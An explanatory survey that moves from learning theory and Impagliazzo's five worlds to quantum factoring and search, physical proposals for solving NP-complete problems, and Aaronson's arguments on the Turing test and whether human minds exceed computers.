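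Counting hypotheses does not work when they involve continuous quantities, as in "the engine is safe between a and b degrees". The number of examples needed then depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For intervals it is two, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points must also contain the middle one. A set of hypotheses with finite VC dimension needs only a finite number of examples. If the dimension is infinite, then for some distributions no finite number is enough, and Aaronson writes that in those cases one really is in the position Hume described.

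This does not refute Hume, because the theorem assumes that the true rule is in H and that the next raven comes from the same distribution as the first 500. Someone who doubts that the future resembles the past will also doubt the second assumption. Even if Hume's doubts are answered, complexity theory adds a separate difficulty. The evidence may nearly determine the next observation even though no feasible computation can work out what to expect. Only a logically omniscient agent, an idealised agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows, could ignore this difficulty.

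Aaronson considers the assumption of an unchanging distribution the model's most serious drawback. It suits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein predicting phenomena unlike any yet observed. He agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that science looks for explanations that also cover new cases, such as what would happen if the Sun suddenly disappeared. He considers finding a mathematical model of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem, though he sees progress in models where the learner can run controlled experiments.

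Valiant had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. In his theory, a learned concept only has to work on natural inputs, so he suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities". This view is hard to reconcile with physics, where Einstein learned a good deal by imagining himself chasing a beam of light.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle that appealing to simplicity doesn't resolve. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date, say 1 January 2030, and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The second sounds simpler, but to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a complicated definition with a date in it. Aaronson doesn't claim to solve the riddle, but he points out that translating between the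 two vocabularies lengthens a description by at most a constant factor. This matters less as the hypotheses become more complicated, so he calls grue a "small-n effect". Descriptions can become exponentially longer, however, in a language that lacks some means of expression altogether, such as "for all" and "there exists". He thinks the question of why "green" suits the world better than "grue" is more about the world than about language.

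### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) described five worlds, any of which might be the real one as far as anyone could prove. He illustrated them with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who summed the numbers from 1 to 100 in class. Gauss's teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can present himself.

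In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something close to it holds, and Grouse has no chance. Learning also becomes easy. The question "Is there a program of at most this length that reproduces these examples within this many steps?" is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed program by running it. A learner could therefore find the simplest program that fits the data without the 40,000-year search. Impagliazzo expected that, from an expert's inputs and outputs, it could learn any task people can do. It could learn to recognise grammatical English from correct and incorrect sentences alone, provided that people use some simple algorithm for it. It could also learn to imitate any person or computer, so no code would be safe and no one could prove their identity from a distance.

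In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, for any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. Hard problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse might need a week to come up with one that takes Gauss a day to solve. On most data generated by a feasible process, a learner would do nearly as well as in Algorithmica. Impagliazzo saw two catches. First, the cases people care about may be untypical. An engineer wants the smallest circuit for a job, and the fast methods might fail on exactly those circuits. Second, the time to solve a problem may depend on the time it took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. All the time spent so far then counts as time spent thinking up the next problem, so the total triples with each one. If the first problem took one second to think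 up, the total after solving the twentieth would be about 110 years.

Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of his five worlds. NP problems are hard on average there, yet one-way functions do not exist. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains that in this world it is easy to create hard problems, but not hard problems with known solutions. General methods of problem-solving mostly fail. A general method of learning would work, however, because Impagliazzo and Levin had shown that without one-way functions, it is possible to learn the behaviour of an unknown algorithm from its inputs and outputs, in polynomial time on average. A very capable machine in Pessiland would therefore be very good at imitating behaviour it had observed, but often poor at solving problems.

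One-way functions exist in both of the remaining worlds, so Grouse can set problems whose answers he knows but Gauss cannot find. In Minicrypt, people can communicate privately only if they have shared a secret beforehand. In Cryptomania, strangers can agree on a secret in public, so Grouse can also tell a favourite pupil the answer while Gauss listens, without Gauss learning it. Impagliazzo does not discuss learners in these two worlds, but by the sealed-box argument, both contain rules with short programs that no polynomial-time learner can learn. In Cryptomania, no such learner can solve Eve's problem either.

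He thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world as far as anyone knew, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Because P versus NP is still open, nobody knows which world we live in.

### Why large networks train when tiny ones can be hard

Some learning problems can be proved hard without relying on cryptography. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a very small network with n inputs and three nodes in two layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds reproduces a given set of training examples exactly. For a single node, linear programming answers the same question in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest extended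 the result to other simple networks and left open the case of nodes with smoothly varying outputs. Later researchers proved similar hardness for one type of continuous node.

Yet companies routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the worst training sets of each size, and a collection of photographs need not resemble those. It also concerns fitting every training example, and a useful network may get some wrong.

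The theorem also fixes the network in advance. Kearns and Valiant describe a case, due to Leonard Pitt and Valiant, in which a more generous choice of hypotheses makes a hard problem easy. Suppose a mushroom is edible if it passes either of two checklists, as in "(brown and ringed) or (white and spotted)". Finding two checklists that fit the data is NP-hard. But the same rule can be written as

(brown or white) and (brown or spotted) and (ringed or white) and (ringed or spotted)

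This is a single checklist whose entries are "or" clauses, and the crossing-out method can learn it. With 63 features there are about 8,000 possible entries, few enough to test in seconds.

This requires more data, because a list of such clauses can express far more rules than two plain checklists can. For 1% error and a 0.1% chance of failure, the bound on the number of examples rises from about 14,500 to about 550,000. Giving a network many more weights than the task needs may make training easier in a similar way, and Blum and Rivest's advice to choose a network and an input encoding that suit the problem is consistent with this idea. This is only an analogy, though, because the theorem about checklists does not cover the methods engineers use to train large networks.

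The cryptographic results hold for every form of hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, so using a larger network does not get around them. If RSA is secure against ordinary computers, no feasible training run on such computers will produce a network that can decrypt Alice's messages, however many examples Eve generates. The success of large networks on photographs and ordinary prose is therefore evidence that such data contain patterns that a feasible search can find, which having enough examples does not guarantee.

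## Limits of engineering and limits of principle, 1994 to 2005

The hardness results described so far concern ordinary computers. For decades this hardly seemed a restriction, because a problem that takes polynomial time on one design of computer takes polynomial time on nearly all the others. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor stated the general belief as the thesis that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computing device in a number of steps polynomial in the resources the device uses. Computer scientists believed this because every proposed counterexample had failed. Shor pointed out that most of those counterexamples relied on classical mechanics, whereas the universe is quantum mechanical.

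Better hardware, algorithms or data could remove an engineering limit, but a limit of principle holds for every system that obeys mathematics and known physics. If the thesis is true, a problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in polynomial time is infeasible for every physical device, so its difficulty is a limit of principle. If it is false, a different machine might remove the difficulty. In 1994 Shor found a problem of great practical importance for which the thesis appears to be false.

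### How a quantum computer factors numbers

The state of n quantum bits is described by 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. A measurement gives just one string and destroys the rest of the information. The probability of getting a particular string is the square of the size of its amplitude. Loading 2ⁿ candidate answers into a quantum computer and then measuring it is therefore no better than guessing.

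Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. If a computation reaches the same string by two routes, one with amplitude ½ and the other with −½, the amplitudes cancel and measurement will never produce that string. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers add up, and for most problems no one knows how to do this.

Factoring has a regularity that makes it possible. Take 33, the number from the RSA example, and divide successive powers of 7 by it. The remainders are 7, 16, 13, 25, 10, 4, 28, 31, 19 and 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is ten. Halfway through, the fifth power leaves 10. Since 10² leaves 1, the number 33 must divide 10² − 1, which is 9 × 11. And 9 shares the factor 3 with 33, while 11 shares the factor 11. (If 7 had not worked, another starting number probably would have.)

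An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which may have hundreds of digits when the number to be factored does. A quantum computer can work on a vast range of exponents at once and then apply a quantum version of the Fourier transform, a standard tool for finding periods. The amplitudes mostly cancel, except at values that reveal the period. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of digits of the number to be factored.

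In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor recalled that he made no progress until he saw a paper by Dan Simon, which described a contrived problem that a quantum computer could solve far faster than the best classical algorithm. He first worked on discrete logarithms, a problem related to factoring that cryptographers also rely on. Once he had solved that, factoring was fairly easy.

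Mathematicians had failed to find a fast way to factor numbers, but nobody had proved that none existed. Shor found a fast method that requires a quantum computer. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to build such a machine, which would need very precise control and almost complete isolation from its surroundings. He also observed that any efficient general method for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer would factor numbers efficiently. So either the thesis is false, or ordinary computers can factor quickly, or large quantum computers are impossible for some reason not yet known.

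The hardware has improved a good deal since then. Spiropulu and Neven (2026) credit Google's quantum team, which Neven leads, with the first quantum computations that classical supercomputers could not perform and with a demonstration of error correction. Neither achievement involved factoring a number that ordinary computers cannot factor.

### The square-root limit on quantum search

Factoring is probably not NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm left open whether a quantum computer could solve satisfiability or Clique in polynomial time. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) answered part of this question.

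Suppose a list has N entries, one of them marked, and the only way to find it is to ask about entries one by one. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 questions on average. Lov Grover found a quantum method that needs a number proportional to √N, or about 800 questions for a list of a million. It works as follows:

1. Give every entry the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Ask the question about all entries together, in a way that flips the sign of the marked entry's amplitude.
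3. Apply an operation that turns this difference in sign into a difference in size. The marked entry's amplitude is now about three times as large as before.
4. Repeat. Each round adds roughly another 2/√N to the marked amplitude, so after k rounds the probability of seeing the marked entry is about 4k²/N. An ordinary search that has asked k questions has a probability of k/N.

Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum method can do essentially better. When any such method runs on a list of N entries with none marked, its amplitude is spread over all the entries, so some entry gets very little in total across all the questions. If that entry is then marked and the method runs again, the computation barely changes. Because quantum states evolve linearly, later steps cannot magnify the small difference. Only further questions can add to it, and a measurement is unlikely to detect the difference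 until the method has asked a number of questions proportional to √N.

For a formula with n variables, quantum search takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps. At a billion steps per second, a quantum computer could search the assignments for 100 variables in 13 days, while checking them one by one at the same speed would take 40 trillion years. With 200 variables, the quantum search would also take 40 trillion years.

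This theorem covers only methods that treat the problem as a black box, but a program can read a formula and exploit its structure. As Bennett and colleagues emphasised, the theorem does not rule out quantum computers solving NP-complete problems in polynomial time. In his doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (2004), Aaronson wrote that proving they cannot do so seemed far beyond anyone's ability, even assuming P ≠ NP.

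Most researchers nevertheless conjecture that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. One reason, according to *Theory of quantum computation* (2000), is the widespread belief that solving an NP-complete problem is essentially a search with no structure to exploit. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 weakens this reason. On large enough formulas, the new 3-SAT algorithms take fewer steps on an ordinary computer than Grover's method takes on a quantum one, so 3-SAT has more usable structure than researchers thought. The new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

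Quantum computers also have a proved upper limit. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by adding up the contributions of all its computational paths, one path at a time. This may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. Every problem a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is therefore in PSPACE, and no quantum computer can solve an uncomputable problem.

### Soap films, real numbers and spaceships

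In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson collected proposals for solving NP-complete problems efficiently with physical processes other than quantum computing, which probably cannot do so. He set two rules for judging them: count every resource, and take all known physics into account. In a blog post with the same title, Fortnow and Gasarch (2005) summed up the answer to whether any such process can work as "No."

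Some proposals use a physical system that settles into its state of lowest energy. Connecting several pegs with lines of the smallest total length, adding extra junctions where they help, is an NP-hard problem. In *P=NP* (2004), Bringsjord and Taylor proposed solving it by putting the pegs between two glass plates, dipping them in soapy water and looking at the film. They argued that P equals NP because the dipping takes only a moment and an ordinary computer can simulate classical physics efficiently.

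The argument's weak point is its assumption that the soap film always forms the shortest network. With four pegs at the corners of a 4 cm by 3 cm rectangle, the film can form an H shape with a total length of about 9.2 cm. It can also form an H turned through a right angle, with a length of about 9.9 cm. Any small change to this second shape would make it longer, so a film that settles into it stays there, just as a rock stays in a mountain crevice although there is lower ground beyond the ridge.

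Aaronson tested the claim that soap films reliably form the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, using glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. He tried three to seven pegs. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but often didn't with more, and dipping the same pegs again could give an entirely different result. Sometimes the film left a peg unconnected. Even with four or five pegs, it could take about ten seconds to settle. The experiment was small, but a few failures are enough to refute a claim of reliability.

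The quantum adiabatic algorithm, proposed by Edward Farhi and colleagues, is a more sophisticated version of the soap-film approach. It starts a quantum system in an easily prepared state of lowest energy, then slowly changes the forces on it until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer. If the change is slow enough, quantum theory guarantees that the system ends in that state. The first simulations suggested that polynomial time was enough, but they only covered problems with up to about 20 variables. Van Dam, Mosca and Vazirani later constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version provably takes exponential time.

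Analogue machines that calculate with real numbers of unlimited precision would be very powerful. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine able to add, subtract, multiply, divide and round down such numbers in one step each could solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. It would pack an exponential amount of information into single numbers. Squaring doubles a number's length, so a machine that starts from 2 needs only 230 squarings to reach a number with about 10⁶⁹ binary digits. The holographic bound, physicists' best estimate of the most information a region can hold, is about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of the region's surface. A few more squarings would exceed the limit for any device that could fit in a room.

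Aaronson applied the same reasoning in *Memrefuting* to a later claim about devices called memcomputing machines. Its defenders said that another encoding of the information could overcome the difficulty, but never mentioned one. He replied that even for moderately large inputs this was "no longer a hardware issue; it's a fundamental physics issue".

Another idea is to use relativity. A traveller would leave a computer running on Earth, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and come back when it had finished. Less time passes for the traveller, so the answer could be ready after ten years on board even if the computer ran for 40 trillion years. But the energy needed grows by the same factor as the time saved. For this trip, every kilogram of the spaceship would need about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a quarter of an hour, and each additional variable in the formula would double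 the amount. The fuel tank would have to be exponentially large, so even light would take exponentially long to cross it.

Some writers have proposed machines that would solve uncomputable problems by doing the first step in one second, the next in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two seconds. Aaronson calculated that the time per step would shrink to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, in fewer than 150 steps. Most physicists think shorter times have no meaning.

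### A program for a time machine

Some solutions of Einstein's equations allow a path through space and time that returns to its own past. There is no evidence that such loops exist, but researchers can work out what a computer could do with one, and the program is very short.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a rule for avoiding time travel paradoxes. The state that enters the time loop may be probabilistic, but the probabilities must be the same when it comes out. Suppose a man goes back in time and kills his grandfather. If he is born with probability ½, he kills his grandfather with probability ½, and so he is born with probability ½, which is consistent.

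To solve a satisfiability problem, number all the possible assignments from 0 upwards and put this program in the loop:

- If the assignment satisfies the formula, leave it unchanged.
- Otherwise, move on to the next assignment. After the last one, return to 0.

The program's output travels back in time and becomes its input. The formula (x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y) has four possible assignments, numbered 0 for both false, 1 for only y true, 2 for only x true and 3 for both true. Only 3 satisfies the formula, so the program sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to itself.

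Under Deutsch's rule, 0 must have probability zero because the program never outputs it. The program outputs 1 only when the input is 0, so 1 also has probability zero, and by the same reasoning so does 2. All the probability is on 3, and anyone who looks at the loop will find the answer there.

Adding the clause (not-x or not-y) makes the formula unsatisfiable. The program now sends 3 back to 0, and the only consistent arrangement gives each assignment a probability of ¼. The user gets one of the four at random, checks it, sees that it fails and concludes that there is no solution.

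The program runs once, whether the formula has two variables or a thousand. Even with a thousand, no computer searches through the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, because the answer follows from the requirement of consistency alone. Deutsch thought the real paradox of time travel was that knowledge can appear without anyone having worked to find it. Aaronson illustrates it with a *Star Trek* film in which the crew travels back to 1986 and gives a company the formula for a material that the company was going to invent.

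Fortnow extended the program to PSPACE-complete problems, so a time loop could also determine who wins from any position in Hex. A loop without quantum effects could solve no harder problems, because an ordinary computer with polynomial memory can find a consistent arrangement without one, given enough time. The loop could not determine whether an arbitrary program halts. These results all depend on Deutsch's rule, and such loops would also allow faster-than-light signals.

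### The NP Hardness Assumption

Aaronson proposed that physicists might eventually treat the failure of all these schemes as a principle, like the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. His NP Hardness Assumption is that no physical means can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If this is true, there can be no time loops of the kind just described, no physical system can store a real number with unlimited precision, and quantum mechanics must be exactly linear. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd had shown that even a slight nonlinearity would let an error-free quantum computer magnify the tiny difference that defeats quantum search, and so solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

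He also stated the assumption with specific numbers instead of growth rates. In the friendship example, the question is whether a network of 100 million people contains 10 million who are all friends with each other. The assumption is that no physical procedure can answer this in general, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right, within 10⁸⁰ seconds as the user experiences them.

One objection to treating the NP Hardness Assumption as a principle of physics is that such a principle should forbid something outright, whereas the assumption implies only that it would take too long. Aaronson answers that the second law of thermodynamics is similar. The air in a room will eventually gather on one side, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of molecules. He admits, however, that the second law rests on elementary statistics, while a mathematician could refute the NP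 Hardness Assumption by proving P = NP with a practical algorithm. He therefore divides the assumption into a mathematical part, that no clever algorithm exists, and a physical part, that no device speeds up blind search exponentially.

It is harder to say why the principle should concern NP-complete problems in particular. In 1990 a physicist could have proposed that factoring was physically infeasible, and Shor's algorithm would have made the proposal look rash four years later. Aaronson answers that factoring has special structure, and that a fast method for it would be far less astonishing than one for NP-complete problems. A fast method for NP-complete problems would find the shortest efficient description of any data, as in Impagliazzo's Algorithmica, and Aaronson thinks that whoever had it would be "almost like gods".

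This shows how much depends on the assumption but does not make it true. As with the thesis that Shor's algorithm undermined, the evidence for it is that people proposed counterexamples that failed. The evidence for this assumption is somewhat stronger because the proposals failed for definite physical reasons, such as the energy needed for fast travel and the linearity of quantum mechanics. But those reasons mostly concern blind search. Nobody has shown that they also rule out a device that exploits a problem's structure.

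### How much the universe could have computed

Physics also limits the total amount of computation, whatever the algorithm. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) started from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that the number of elementary operations a system can perform per second is at most proportional to its energy. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

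Lloyd applied the same calculation to the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. He assumed a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of ten billion years, which give a mass of roughly 10⁵¹ kilograms and about 10¹⁰² operations per second. The universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations in that time, and its matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. These figures are rough and might change with a quantum theory of gravity, which does not yet exist.

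A brute-force search through every string of n bits takes at least 2ⁿ operations. By Lloyd's formula, all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. That is about 2⁴⁰⁰, enough to search strings of about 400 bits if the matter had done nothing else. Quantum search doubles that length to about 800 bits. The number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times as old could search strings only six or seven bits longer, or about 13 bits longer with quantum search.

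Lloyd also estimated, on the high side, that all the computers built by 2001 had performed about 10³¹ operations in the previous two years, enough for a brute-force search over 103 bits. Using the whole universe as a computer would extend that search by only about 300 bits.

The limit is on the number of operations, so it restricts a problem only if solving it takes more operations than the limit allows. Edmonds' method for pairing hotel guests, for example, doesn't have to try every combination.

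### Six grades of difficulty

People call a problem "impossible for a computer" for very different reasons. The table lists six, with the discovery or invention that would change each verdict.

| Grade | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | Predicting whether any given program halts | Physics that allows infinitely many steps in a finite time |
| Proved intractable | Perfect play in generalised chess | A device that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently |
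| Intractable if a conjecture holds | Satisfiability, Clique | A polynomial-time algorithm, or a device such as a time loop |
| Hard only for one kind of machine | Factoring, on ordinary computers | A large quantum computer, or a fast classical method |
| Beyond the physical budget | Trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate proofs of 1,000 bits | A method that avoids trying them all, or a correction to the physics |
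| Beyond present technology | Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys of a common type of cipher | Faster machines, or more of them |

Uncomputability is the clearest limit of principle. No mathematical discovery can remove it, and the physics needed to remove it conflicts with what physicists believe about very short times. Results on whether any procedure can predict the behaviour of every AI system concern this kind of limit.

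The proof that generalised chess has no polynomial-time algorithm applies only to ordinary computers. Every problem a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is smaller than EXP. A fast quantum program for generalised chess therefore remains logically possible, though hardly anyone expects one.

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, whom Aaronson cites, proved that any circuit that solves a certain simple problem in logic for all inputs of size 610 needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, more than the number of operations in the history of the universe. The result depends on no conjecture, and it also rules out storing the answers in a table of practical size. However, it applies only to circuits made of ordinary logic gates.

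The difficulty of satisfiability is a limit of principle only if P differs from NP and the physical part of Aaronson's assumption is correct. The difficulty of factoring is more clearly a limit of engineering, because engineers could remove it by building a machine that known physics appears to allow. The limits that researchers have proved for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also apply only to one kind of machine.

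The last two grades in the table both describe a fixed amount of work. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years. A kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's speed limit could test them all in less than a billionth of a second, even at a thousand operations per key, but no one knows how to build such a computer. The limit on testing the keys is therefore an engineering limit, though an extreme one. All the matter in the universe would not be enough to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ proofs, even with quantum search.

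A limit of principle on a general problem may not affect a particular case. No program can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but a program that prints one line and stops will clearly halt. Anyone arguing that a machine can't do a particular task therefore has to show that the task includes the hard cases and that an approximate answer wouldn't be good enough. Cryptographers can often show this because they choose the cases themselves. Nobody has proved it for tasks such as planning or scientific research.

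### Quantum computers and superintelligence

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue against some authors' hope that quantum computers would make a superintelligence possible by removing the limits on ordinary computers. They call it a misconception that quantum computers can solve uncomputable problems, and add that a speed-up for certain special problems is not a general increase in computing power. They also looked at quantum versions of existing AI methods. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, they found reports of quadratic speed-ups in decision-making, but the program still has to interact with its environment, which takes as long as before.

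Their point about uncomputable problems is a theorem. They sometimes overstate the case on NP-complete problems, writing that quantum algorithms "certainly cannot" solve the hardest problems in NP, which is still a conjecture. They conclude more carefully that if anyone achieves superintelligence, it will not be "solely through quantum technologies". This leaves open whether an ordinary computer could be enough. A machine might far exceed the best humans without solving NP-complete problems quickly, since humans do not appear to solve them quickly either.

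Spiropulu and Neven are much more hopeful. They suggest that if quantum processes in the brain give rise to consciousness, only "Quantum AI", free of the limitations of classical computation, could expand human consciousness. The premise about the brain is speculative. Even if it is correct, such a machine would escape only the limits specific to classical computers, such as the apparent difficulty of factoring. It could not solve the halting problem, and its blind searches would still take exponential time.

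## Aaronson's argument about machines and minds, 1980 to 2011

Spiropulu and Neven's suggestion about quantum processes in the brain belongs to a long line of arguments that people can do something no ordinary computer can. Aaronson separates two questions that these arguments tend to mix. The metaphysical question is whether a program that behaved exactly like a person would understand anything or have experiences, and the practical one is whether anybody could write such a program.

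Alan Turing tried to keep the two apart in 1950 with the test now named after him. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program, and the program passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Aaronson complains that critics of AI often call machine thought impossible in principle, then support this with a list of things they say no program will ever do, such as falling in love or composing a symphony. If someone asks what would follow if a program did all of them, the critics usually add more things to the list.

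### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The anti-AI arguments that interest Aaronson most start with the practical question. They name a task that people can supposedly perform and computers can't, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a "sword-in-the-stone" test. The most famous comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who presented it in 1959, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*. In outline:

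1. Suppose a program can do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can do. It works by fixed rules, and those rules form a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then Gödel's method yields a true statement G that F can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and hence that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something the program can't, which contradicts the first step.

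The argument depends on step 3. In the usual systems, F itself can prove "if F is consistent, then G", so the mathematician's only advantage would be knowing that F is consistent.

Aaronson summarises three replies. The first is that a computer need not work within a system that anyone knows to be sound. People make occasional mistakes, and if a program may make them too, Gödel's theorem no longer applies to it. The second is that mathematicians can't reliably tell whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he meant to build arithmetic, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. The third is that a programmer can easily make a computer print "I believe that F is consistent" and answer follow-up questions about its reasons. Lucas and Penrose would object that the machine doesn't understand what it prints, but then they are judging it by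 what goes on inside it, and no longer have a test that it fails. Penrose answered his critics at length in *Shadows of the Mind*, but Aaronson finds his answers unconvincing.

### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a metaphysical argument against machine understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to produce answers that Chinese speakers find sensible, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

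According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle relied on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax, the rule-governed handling of symbols, isn't enough for semantics, their meaning. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Part of his case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that a program is the same on any hardware, so its definition leaves out whatever biological powers the brain uses to produce thought.

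The best-known response, the System Reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, book and paper does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Nothing a machine does could count against Searle's position. According to Aaronson, Searle made clear that if his best friend turned out to have a microchip in place of a brain, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person. Penrose's position was easier to refute, because he held that no computer could match human behaviour. In the comments under his 2011 announcement of the essay, Aaronson gave Penrose "enormous credit" for seeing that anyone who denies that the brain is a complicated ordinary computer needs an explanation in terms of physics or biology, though Aaronson found Penrose's specific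 ideas crazy.

### The lookup table

Against Penrose, Aaronson argues that computability theory, including Gödel's theorem, can't pose any obstacle to passing the Turing test.

1. People decide that someone else has a mind after exchanging a limited amount of information. A few seconds is often enough, but to be generous, allow 10²⁰ bits. That is about 40 billion bits a second for eighty years.
2. There are only finitely many conversations within that limit, including the unfinished ones.
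3. Imagine a table that lists every possible conversation so far and, next to each, what one particular person would say or do next.
4. A program that finds the current conversation in the table and gives the listed reply behaves just like that person for as long as the test lasts.
5. The program always halts, so the task is computable.

A task is computable if a suitable program exists, even if nobody can find it. One of the possible tables is the right one, so nobody has to know how to fill it in. The argument also holds if people have souls or if their brains exploit undiscovered physics, because it depends only on their outward behaviour over a bounded time.

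Penrose saw the difficulty and replied that one can just as well imagine computers holding lists of false theorems, or random mixtures of true and false ones. He asked how anybody could know which computer to trust. He granted that a program might match a mathematician's output by luck, but said this was absurdly unlikely. This is a fair point about explanation, since a table doesn't show how anyone finds out which statements are true, but it fails as a defence of the original claim. Aaronson asks why we should bring in computability theory, which is only about which programs exist, if we have to look inside the machine to decide whether it understands.

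Aaronson thinks Penrose would have done better to reply that the table is much too big. Penrose would then have to claim that, for every program that passes the test, the running time, the memory or the length of the program must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that no program does essentially better than the table. If this claim is true, no computer that fits in the observable universe can simulate a human brain.

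The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variant, which Aaronson added to the essay in August 2011. Perhaps an efficient program exists, but finding it would take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, though possibly not with a program that people could ever write. (Researchers later tried to prove a version of this for machines that learn from data.)

Aaronson doesn't believe the inefficiency claim, but his criticism of it is mild. Unlike the claim about computability, it isn't trivially false. But there is no compelling evidence for it, and those who think the brain is an efficient ordinary computer can easily explain the lack of evidence. No one is likely to prove the claim soon either, since mathematicians can't yet prove P ≠ NP.

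### How big the table would be

At 200 words a minute and five characters a word, a minute and a half of talk is 1,500 characters. English text is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information. On that estimate, 1,500 characters allow 2¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10⁴⁵¹, compared with some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

A smaller table would store one reply to each thing the judge might type, so the number of entries would depend only on the judge's half of the conversation. If the judge types 750 of the 1,500 characters, this table still needs about 10²²⁶ entries. After about half a minute of conversation, it would need more entries than the universe has atoms. A universe with a thousand times as many atoms would let the judge type ten more characters.

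The table is useful only for proving that a program exists. Aaronson admits that asking how the program's size grows is somewhat awkward, because people can't hold conversations of unlimited length and the Turing test may not make sense for such long conversations. As far as the test does make sense, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass it grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation.

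### Is compactness a sign of understanding?

John McCarthy had mentioned such a lookup table in passing in 1956, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block based an argument against behavioural tests on one. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible one-hour conversation. It would pass an hour-long test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that this thought experiment, nicknamed "Blockhead", is often presented as a decisive objection to the test. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against such tests.

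*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares the judge to the checker in an interactive proof, a method from complexity theory in which the checker asks unpredictable questions until the chance of a fraud passing by luck is negligible. Even if every atom in the universe stored one entry of a machine's lookup table, the table could cover only about one in 10¹⁴⁶ of the things a judge might type in a 1,500-character conversation. A machine that keeps answering sensibly must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored conversations. Shieber (2006) concedes that this turns a logical proof of intelligence into a statistical one, but considers the difference too slight to matter in practice.

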